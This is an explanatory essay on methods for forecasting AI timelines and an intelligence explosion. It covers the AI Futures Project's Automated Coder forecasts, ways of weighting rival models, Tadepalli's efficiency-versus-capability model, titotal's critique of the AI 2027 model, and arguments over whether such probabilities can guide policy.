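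The inputs are quite uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. That doubling time and Kokotajlo's other numbers give a date of November 2027. But a METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because the people who gained most from AI were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.1 and keeping the five-month doubling time gives October 2029.

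The other new method uses revenue. The December 2025 post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had included a crude version, in which the revenue of leading AI companies started at about $20 billion a year, grew 4.1-fold annually and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The August version relates revenue to capability instead of to the date, so a slowdown in chip supply also slows the forecast. It uses the past trend, in which revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a guess at how much a company would earn when it reached the Automated Coder. Readers discussing the AI Futures Project's post online objected that financing deals could raise revenue without a gain in capability, and that competition could hold revenue down while capability rose.

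Each author chose their own weights for the three methods. They gave uplift the most weight because the level of uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon or revenue it would have. Kokotajlo gave uplift a weight of 49.9%, and his median date under that method was October 2027. The three methods produced similar dates, which surprised the authors.

Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder, after adjustment by judgement, assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

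| Author | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's because the three methods agreed. He also moved the date one month earlier after comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress seemed to be about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

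Halstead thought the model's forecasts were too confident, so he cut the chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* gives one way to interpret these cuts. If Halstead thought there was a 20% chance that the model was broken, his figures would imply that, if it was broken, the chance of an Automated Coder was about 20% by 2030 and a little over 40% by 2035. Those seem reasonable beliefs for someone without a trusted model, so the cuts look moderate.

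The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo took it to be. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They mostly chose inputs without looking at the results first, although Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he chose his uplift numbers. The methods also share the model's assumptions about how fast effective compute grows.

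The three methods' agreement is even weaker evidence about takeoff. All three set the same input, the effective compute at which coding is fully automated. After that point the model works the same way for all of them, so an error in its equation for research taste would affect all three takeoff forecasts.

Halstead did mix different assumptions about takeoff. Because the model leaves out AI's effect on chips, he gave equal chances to four upper limits on the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. To allow for unknown steps that must happen one after another, he also imposed a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. These are rough guesses, but readers can see them and try others.

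In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's numbers had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They could not establish which part of the model was wrong. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is beyond the Automated Coder, and is reached when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones.

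### Where the weights come from

The weights in a mixture are guesses, but a forecaster who uses one model has also chosen weights, namely 1 for that model and 0 for the rest. In the example with forecasts of 5%, 30% and 70%, the choice of weights matters less than it might seem.

| Weights | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 28% |
| Equal | 35% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 41% |
| All on one model | 5%, 30% or 70% |

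Two people who disagree about which extreme model is twice as good as the other end up 13 points apart. If each chose their favourite, they would be 65 points apart. (Weights can also come from how well each model has fitted past data, if there are data that distinguish between them.)

Deciding what counts as a separate model is harder. If someone publishes a slightly changed version of the 70% model, and a forecaster weights all four equally, the forecast rises from 35% to 44% without any new evidence. Takeoff models carry this risk because Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Chan and colleagues all use a Jones-type equation. Giving each a full share would count that equation three times.

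One remedy is to weight assumptions instead of papers. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, growth accelerates if the elasticity of substitution σ is at least 1, but not if it is lower. Someone who accepts those values and thinks there is a 30% chance that σ is below 1 should therefore give acceleration a 70% chance, however many papers assume each value of σ.

A mixture can also count the same evidence more than once. The November update lists half a dozen approaches, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. But several of them depend on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, on Anthropic's account of how much of its research AI does, or on what staff report about their productivity. If people at AI companies overestimate how much AI helps them, several of these forecasts will be too early for the same reason. Their close agreement is therefore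 much weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated methods would be.

### Models that can both be right

The formula for a mixture treats only one of the models as right, but some models of takeoff describe different parts of the same process. A reader in the online discussion of *Model Combination and Adjustment* raised this problem and suggested that a combined model may describe a process with several sub-processes better than a choice between separate models.

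In the network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, software and chip technology can accelerate together even if each would fizzle alone. If a software model and a chip model both predict a fizzle with certainty, any weighted mixture of them also gives a fizzle a probability of 1, because neither model includes the link between the two feedback loops. To account for the possible acceleration, a forecaster has to build a combined model and give it its own weight.

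### The weight of "none of these"

A mixture can also be too confident if every model in it is wrong. Cotra reserved 10% for this possibility, and Davidson's account of economists' ignorance served a similar purpose. Such a reserve needs both a weight and a probability, but no model supplies the probability.

A forecaster can calculate how much the forecast depends on the possibility that none of the named models is right. Suppose the weighted average of the named models' forecasts is 28%, and "none of these" has a weight of 20%. The named models then contribute 22.4 percentage points (80% of 28%), and the unknown case adds between 0 and 20, so the forecast lies between about 22% and 42%. If the forecaster would guess 20% without any model, the unknown case adds 4 points and the forecast is about 26%.

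The right weight depends on how often models in the field turn out to be seriously wrong. The retraction rates in *Probing the Improbable* suggest 1% or less, but Ord and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, and they come from medical research, where researchers can usually test their claims. Within about a year, the AI Futures Project has had to do one major rebuild of its model and has had one large surprise. That suggests a weight well above Cotra's 10%, though two cases from one group are too few to set an exact number.

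There is also no way to remove the problem completely, because the weight on "none of these" could be wrong too. As Ord and colleagues note, an argument can allow for errors in its parts, but it takes a further argument to allow for an error in the whole.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Some forecasters combine odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The usual method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two equally weighted forecasts is the square root of the product of their odds, and converts the result back into a probability. With the original weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, this method combines the forecasts of 5%, 30% and 70% into 21%, compared with 28% in the ordinary mixture.

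The methods differ most when one forecast is extreme. These examples give two forecasts equal weight.

| Forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9% |
| One in a billion and 50% | 25% | 0.003% |
| 0% and 50% | 25% | 0% |

If the forecasts come from rival models, and the weights are the probabilities that each model is right, the rules of probability require averaging the probabilities they forecast. For example, if two models have equal weight, and one gives an event a probability of zero while the other gives it 50%, the combined forecast should be 25%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would give zero instead, because that method gives the most influence to the kind of extreme figure that *Probing the Improbable* warns about.

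Averaging odds makes more sense for the opinions of people who have all tried to take everything into account. Someone who gives 1% may have evidence that the others lack, and an average of probabilities largely ignores the difference between 1% and one in a billion. But averaging odds requires trusting that the person has good reasons for being so confident.

For moderate forecasts, the choice of method hardly matters. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a little under a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, Halstead's gave 60% and Lifland's 50%. With equal weights, both methods give a combined chance of roughly two in three.

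## The case for using models to learn what matters, not to forecast

A mixture of models still produces a single probability, and some researchers think models are more useful for working out what follows from an assumption, where the threshold between a fizzle and an explosion lies, or which measurement would be most informative. A model can help with these questions even if nobody trusts its forecast.

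### What a false model can show

The best-known defence of this approach comes from biology. Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) is about how to model species whose genes, ages and environments all change at once. A complete model might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Levins thought that even if a computer could solve the equations, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to us.

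Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they can't maximise generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists gave up generality and made precise predictions about particular species. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism and wrote general equations with exact solutions. Levins preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and predicted only which of two things would be larger.

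Models of takeoff vary in the same way. The AI Futures Model is like the fishery models because it uses 33 parameters to describe leading AI companies in detail and produces dates. The simple growth equation is closer to the physicists' approach. Ord's theorem about generation times gives up precision, since it shows whether growth can become infinite but not when.

Philosophers have disputed how strict the trade-off is. According to *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argue that in some cases these properties of a model cannot vary independently. Levins's practical advice doesn't depend on a strict trade-off, because extra detail is a drawback whenever nobody can measure the extra parameters.

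A simple model has a different weakness, in that its result may come from its simplifications rather than from the cause it is meant to represent. Levins's remedy was to study the same question with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result probably comes from the shared assumption.

For example, Levins used three models to study species in unpredictable environments. One had two separate habitats, another had a continuous range of conditions, and the third included genetics. All three implied that such species evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. By contrast, a standard equation implies that species that breed faster have smaller average populations, but adding a term for predators can reverse this result, so Levins concluded that biologists could not assert it as a fact.

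The philosopher Michael Weisberg described this practice as one of three kinds of idealisation, or deliberate distortion in a theory, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). Some scientists distort a theory to make a problem solvable and plan to remove the distortion later. Others include only the most important causes. A third practice is to keep several incompatible models because each captures a different cause. In *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, Weisberg interprets Levins's article as mainly a justification for using multiple idealised models.

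It is reasonable to use models of takeoff to learn what matters rather than to forecast. Whitfill and Wu study what happens when experiments run short of chips, while Trammell studies what happens when researchers get in each other's way. Both problems could be real, and someone who chose one model as the best would stop learning about the other problem.

### Two conditions for an explosion

The most developed recent example is Tadepalli's (2026) model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It starts from an odd implication of the Jones-type equation's treatment of research effort as a single quantity, which is that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

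Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli holds the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed, and sets the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks at 0.61, so abundant work on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another.

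Putting numbers into the model's equation shows why both kinds of progress matter. The figures below are multiples of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | AI labour 1,000 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 2 | 960 |

Greater capability achieves nothing here when there is little AI labour, because the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks. If only half the tasks are automated, humans still have to do the other half, so even unlimited AI labour could not raise output much more than sixfold.

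To find the conditions for an explosion, suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% (mu). With λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, as in the Jones-type equation, a software intelligence explosion happens if and only if

λη > β  and  λμ > (1 − σ)β

If the first condition fails, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to keep up with the difficulty of finding new ideas. If the second fails, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. Dividing each condition's left side by its right side gives the efficiency returns and the capability returns, and both must be above 1. The lower of the two replaces r in the earlier formula for the growth exponent, so p = 1 + β × (lower returns − 1).

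Tadepalli's model is also a counterexample to the argument that an explosion has to wait until AI can do every research task, because the last human task would always be a bottleneck. In the model, AI never does every task, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. A counterexample only has to be consistent, so this one works even if the model describes real companies incorrectly. Only the further claim that the human share of real research tasks will shrink that quickly needs evidence.

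### Estimating the returns

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns much as Eth and Davidson estimated r. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli also needs to know how much research time goes into long tasks, and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

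To allow for parameter uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. It relies on only 15 test tasks longer than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can take months. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the capability returns to a little under 1.4, and so would assuming that tasks can't substitute for each other at all. Either change alone would leave the condition satisfied, but both together would lower the returns to about 0.5.

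### Why the ranking is the main result

An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this share "is not the probability" of an explosion. The input ranges span the published evidence and don't represent anyone's considered beliefs. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

Tadepalli puts more weight on a ranking of the six inputs by how much each contributes to the uncertainty. If a share q of simulations explode, the variance of the outcome is q × (1 − q), which is about 0.25 when q is 49%. An input's contribution is the amount of this variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned only that input's true value.

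| What researchers learn exactly | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| How much work is in long tasks | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of time horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |
| All inputs except efficiency growth | 24% |

A 45% reduction is substantial, equivalent to the effect of a test that was equally likely to raise the 49% to about 83% or lower it to about 15%. Learning the other five inputs together would be like a test that moved it to about 73% or 25%. An intelligence explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

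Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the likely bottleneck deserves more trust than the 49%. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Both returns have the growth of research staff as their denominator, so an error in that figure could push both above or below 1 but couldn't change which is lower.

The ranking of uncertainties is less secure. Efficiency growth and staff growth affect the efficiency returns equally strongly, and efficiency growth ranks so far above staff growth mainly because Tadepalli gave it a much wider range. That range was a sensible choice, since published estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold, but the ranking depends on it. The ranking also excludes factors missing from the model, such as the bottleneck in experiments. That bottleneck could easily matter more than any of the six inputs, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates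 of how well labour replaces computing power support opposite conclusions.

Levins's test gives some further support. In the models of Eth and Davidson, Trammell, and Tadepalli, software progress with fixed chips and human staff cannot explode unless some version of the returns to research is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a threshold that also depends on efficiency growth, and they list data that AI companies should publish. So there is a fairly strong case for measuring efficiency better. The claim that returns above 1 are enough for an explosion is more fragile, because it holds in Eth and Davidson's model but not in Trammell's or Tadepalli's. However, all of these models assume in a similar way that ideas get steadily harder to find, so their agreement is less independent than Levins wanted.

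### Putting rival views in one diagram

Models can also help people find out what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified disagreements in debates about existential risk from AI. About 37% concerned causal models, 25% forecasts, and 19% facts. Causal models accounted for 40% of the root disagreements, from which others follow.

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to map such disagreements, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each node in the MTAIR diagram is a hypothesis or a disputed question. An arrow from one node to another means a person's answer to the first should affect the probability they give to the second.

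The project's post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the views of Yudkowsky, Hanson, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and an unnamed sceptic. The questions concern AI that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
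| Will capability jump around this level, even without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
| Will many AI systems have similar power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table shows which evidence could help with which dispute. A better estimate of the growth exponent might settle part of the dispute between Christiano and Hanson. It would help much less with the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both expect an explosion but disagree about whether there will be a sudden jump without self-improvement. For that dispute, researchers would need to know whether AI that is almost at this level is almost as capable.

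The diagram gives three conditions for a software explosion. Improvements must not become much harder too quickly, there must be no ceiling just above human level, and previous intelligence must limit progress more than physical processes do. According to the project, the last condition needs more detail because people disagree about which physical processes cannot speed up. The project also acknowledges that it treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one variable.

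They also note that the diagram omits the possibility that hardware and software could explode together even if neither could alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues later built a model of such linked loops. A diagram can therefore be useful partly because the people who draw it notice what they have left out.

### Whether decisions need odds

One objection is that people making decisions need probabilities. A government deciding whether to slow AI development has to weigh the benefits it would lose against the chance of an explosion. Advice to measure efficiency does not help it decide what to do before the measurements arrive.

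Readers are also likely to treat 49% as a forecast whatever the author says. Tadepalli's own conclusion refers to "the likelihood of being in an SIE [software intelligence explosion], 49% of draws". The research organisation GovAI gives the figure on its web page for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* without the warning that it is not a probability.

One reply is that many decisions don't need exact odds. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion if an explosion happened. It is worth taking at any probability above 2%, so someone who puts the probability at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% can agree on it. Requiring companies to report efficiency data is probably a decision like this. But if the precaution cost $20 billion, it would be worth taking only above 40%, and the choice between models would matter a great deal.

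Tadepalli gives another example of a use that seems not to require estimating the odds of an explosion. In the model, a cap that keeps the efficiency returns at or below 1 prevents an explosion, however fast capability improves. Someone who wanted to prevent one would therefore do better to target efficiency than capability. But how far the returns have to fall depends on their true value: about 6% at the central estimate and 60% at the top of the 95% interval. The model helps a government choose between policies, but whether a burdensome cap is worthwhile still depends on how likely an explosion is without one.

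To reduce misreading, authors could lead with conditional results, such as 0% if efficiency grows slowly and 85% if it grows fast. Readers who wanted a forecast would then have to supply their own view of how fast efficiency will grow. That would work better than putting 49% in the abstract and explaining many pages later that it is not a probability.

### Where learning becomes mixing

Tadepalli's analysis already involves some mixing. The figure for efficiency growth combines four estimates with chosen weights.

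| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Only those training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 |

With equal weights, the central estimate of the efficiency returns would be 0.92 instead of 1.07, which is below the threshold of 1. Tadepalli also averages the uncertainty within each estimate but leaves out the disagreement between them, so the lowest estimate is far outside the range used in the simulations. A true mixture of the estimates would have a wider range but would hardly change the headline result. A rough calculation puts the efficiency returns above 1 in about 57% of cases, compared with Tadepalli's 56%.

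The MTAIR diagram maps a disagreement, but it can also be turned into a mixture, a forecast that weights the rival views. Its software accepts a probability for each node and, once every node has one, can calculate the chance of each outcome. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* discusses how to obtain these probabilities from experts. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into similar diagrams with probabilities attached.

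Philosophers also have trouble drawing this distinction. In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley argues that Weisberg's account of keeping several models misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important modern use of multiple models. Climate scientists, for instance, run several models and often combine the results, rather than only keeping the models separate to study different causes.

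Whether the models need to be weighted depends on the question. To learn how a shortage of chips or crowding among researchers would affect progress, someone can study each model separately without judging how likely it is to be right. But estimating the odds of an explosion requires judging how likely each of those causes is to matter, which means weighting the models, at least implicitly.

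## The case that no present model should carry a forecast

Weighting rival models makes sense only if some of them deserve weight. Several critics think none of the current ones do, at least for anyone who wants to base a career, a budget or a law on the result. The most detailed case is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), in which the blogger and computational physicist titotal worked through the equations and code behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project has since replaced that model with the one in *AI Futures Model* (2025), but the old model is still the best public example of how a forecast can depend on choices that few readers notice.

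The critique covers only the arrival of a "superhuman coder", not the takeoff that would follow. If the critique is right, takeoff forecasts are probably even less reliable, because researchers can at least measure progress towards automated coding.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The simpler of the old model's two methods extrapolated time horizons, here at an 80% success rate. It started in 2025 from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth and 45% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The write-up described this faster curve in words, and titotal worked out the equation. With H for the time horizon and t for the number of months since the start,

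H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.6

After 45 months the term in brackets reaches zero and the time horizon becomes infinite. The 45 is the first doubling time divided by the reduction (4.5/0.1), so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

A Reddit user tested the model by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. A calculation shows how this can happen. It uses Lifland's requirement for a superhuman coder, a horizon of ten years (about 20,000 working hours), and leaves out any help that AI gives to research along the way.

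| Starting horizon | Time to reach ten years, exponential curve | Time to reach ten years, faster curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

On the faster curve, AI that starts 60 billion times further back arrives about eight months later.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test. It doesn't help with a more practical problem, which is that the date of infinity depends on just two numbers, and the original model gave one of them, the 10% reduction, no range at all. With a reduction of 5%, infinity is seven and a half years away, and with 15% it is two and a half.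 (Lifland added a range in a later version.)

The write-up offered little support for 10%. One argument was that AI companies had started releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent growth look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, versus every seven months since 2019. But the faster rate was based on few data points and could have been a one-off gain from new training methods.

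The write-up also suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step takes roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about 0.53, so the claim matches a 10% reduction per doubling. But the claim is itself a guess. titotal suspected that long tasks would be especially hard for language models, which have far fewer worked examples to learn from for year-long projects than for short ones.

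The AI Futures Project concedes that its reasoning was underdeveloped, but now thinks the faster curve deserved more than 45%, mainly because of Lifland's argument about infinite time horizons. That argument is a reasonable case for an eventual speed-up, but it doesn't show how quickly one would come. To estimate this, Lifland compared the difficulty of various steps without first checking what his answers implied. Comparing steps measured in hours with steps measured in weeks implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%.

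If these reductions applied from the start of the old model, it would reach infinity in 64 months in the first case and 15 in the second. Lifland chose a median of 8% for the new model, where the reduction applies to effective compute instead of time. He rejected 30% partly because it fits past data badly.

### Where the text and the code differed

Another assumption in the model was that AI would increasingly speed up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder, from about 1.1 times the pace without AI to about 8.5 times. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, the implied pace of AI research in 2022 was only about two-thirds of what it would have been without AI.

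The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up minus 1, but the code interpolated the speed-up itself. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give

code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting the bug moved the median arrival date back by nine months and changed how well the curves fitted past time horizons. titotal had found that the faster curve fitted poorly and the exponential one somewhat better. After the correction, the faster curve fitted well and the exponential one missed the earliest points. The AI Futures Project credits much of the good fit to luck, since it had not checked the fit before publishing. The poor fit that titotal found was therefore evidence of a coding error more than of a wrong curve.

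The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores to predict when AI would reach 1.5, the estimated level of the best human. Such a curve levels off at a ceiling, and when titotal estimated the ceiling from the data alone, it was near the scores AI had already reached. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. The forecasters had some reason to reject a low ceiling, because known solutions already scored 1.0, about twice titotal's estimate.

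The simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement, not the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's own interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first accused the write-up of leaving these dates out, but withdrew the accusation after finding them in a table. The AI Futures Project accepts that the write-up was unclear but denies that it misrepresented the code.

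The publicity also had problems. A widely shared graph of time horizons did not come from the model, and its caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling instead of 10%. The AI Futures Project apologised and later found a further bug in the graph. It also noted that the graph showed longer horizons for 2025 than the model did, so new AI systems would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if compared with the model itself.

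In the time horizon method, corrections prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's numbers, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, accepts several of titotal's points but thinks the main conclusion still stands. That seems right if the conclusion is only that 2027 was a plausible date, but conclusions that relied on the 55% figure do not stand.

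### Six stories from the same data

The broadest objection titotal raised was that the measurements were compatible with very different futures, and correcting the code would not have answered it. METR's graph then had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them. Each curve had three adjustable numbers and grew faster than exponentially, and the two fit almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite time horizon while the other was still at a few months.

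titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that could justify it. The dates below use the thresholds of two *AI 2027* forecasters. Nikola Jurkovic required a time horizon of 1.5 months for a superhuman coder, and Lifland required ten years.

| Story | Date at 1.5 months | Date at ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
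| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues at a steady rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as it has since 2019 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Growth returns to its average rate since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of about ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. Some stories ignore the earliest points and others treat the latest ones as a blip, and each choice has a plausible excuse. Time has since removed part of the range. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still forecasting the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, so the mid-2026 dates were wrong. Fast growth in 2026 does not rule out the levelling-off story, because such a curve looks almost exponential until it gets close to its ceiling, and titotal's choice of ten hours for the ceiling was arbitrary.

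The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that one can draw many lines through the data. Zvi responded that forecasters also use other evidence, such as signs that AI is speeding up research. This is true, but in the old model that evidence entered mostly through the forecasters' judgement, and the 11 data points could not have produced a date by themselves.

### Publishing the least bad model

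Lifland accepted many of the technical criticisms but disagreed about what follows from them. In a comment under the critique, he and Kokotajlo called the model "least bad" and argued that publishing it showed readers where the estimates came from and gave other people something to correct and build on. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their corrections.

In its longer response, the AI Futures Project argues that people cannot avoid relying on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for benefits spread over a career. If they ignore AI because forecasts are speculative, they are in effect assuming advanced AI is far away. If they avoid all long commitments because the future is uncertain, they are treating advanced AI as possibly close. The project concludes that "vibes+modeling is better than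 just vibes alone".

However, using a bad model can be worse than using none. A commenter on titotal's post cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. A bad model does the most harm when it makes people more confident than they would have been without it, and titotal's main complaint about *AI 2027* was that its graphs and appendices had this effect. Even the best available model can do harm if all of them are poor. Zvi agrees that a model has to meet some minimum standard, but thinks the one in *AI 2027* did.

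Publication did expose errors, as Lifland had hoped. titotal declined to offer an alternative model, saying it would also be shaky, but was confident that software improvements alone would not lead to a singularity. That is also a forecast about takeoff, and because titotal did not set out a model for it there, nobody can check it the way titotal checked *AI 2027*. There is therefore a strong case for publishing flawed models, but a weaker one for acting on their numbers, because a model can be well suited to criticism even if its median date is off by years.

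### Probabilities that governments cannot justify

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They have no objection to such estimates as research or as a help to private companies. But they argue that a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of AI models, owes them more justification than a forecaster's hunch.

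They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can use physics and the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the expert forecasters gave 1% or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

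A good track record would not settle who is right about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Much of this applies to takeoff too. Forecasters disagree about which past events resemble it, and the rival equations show that there is no settled theory. The argument about track records applies less well, because most published estimates for a fast takeoff are far above 1%, and scoring works better at higher probabilities. Forecasters can also test themselves on earlier milestones, such as next year's time horizons.

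Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting meaningful milestones. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match humans by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this forecast but thought it hardly mattered for policy, because the question defined "match" by performance in exams. Their argument therefore allows forecasts of coding automation and is stronger against forecasts of what happens afterwards.

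Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they expect these to increase the risk, which is a confident prediction about a subject they consider unpredictable. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities for unique events can still be useful for policy.

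### Planning without a single forecast

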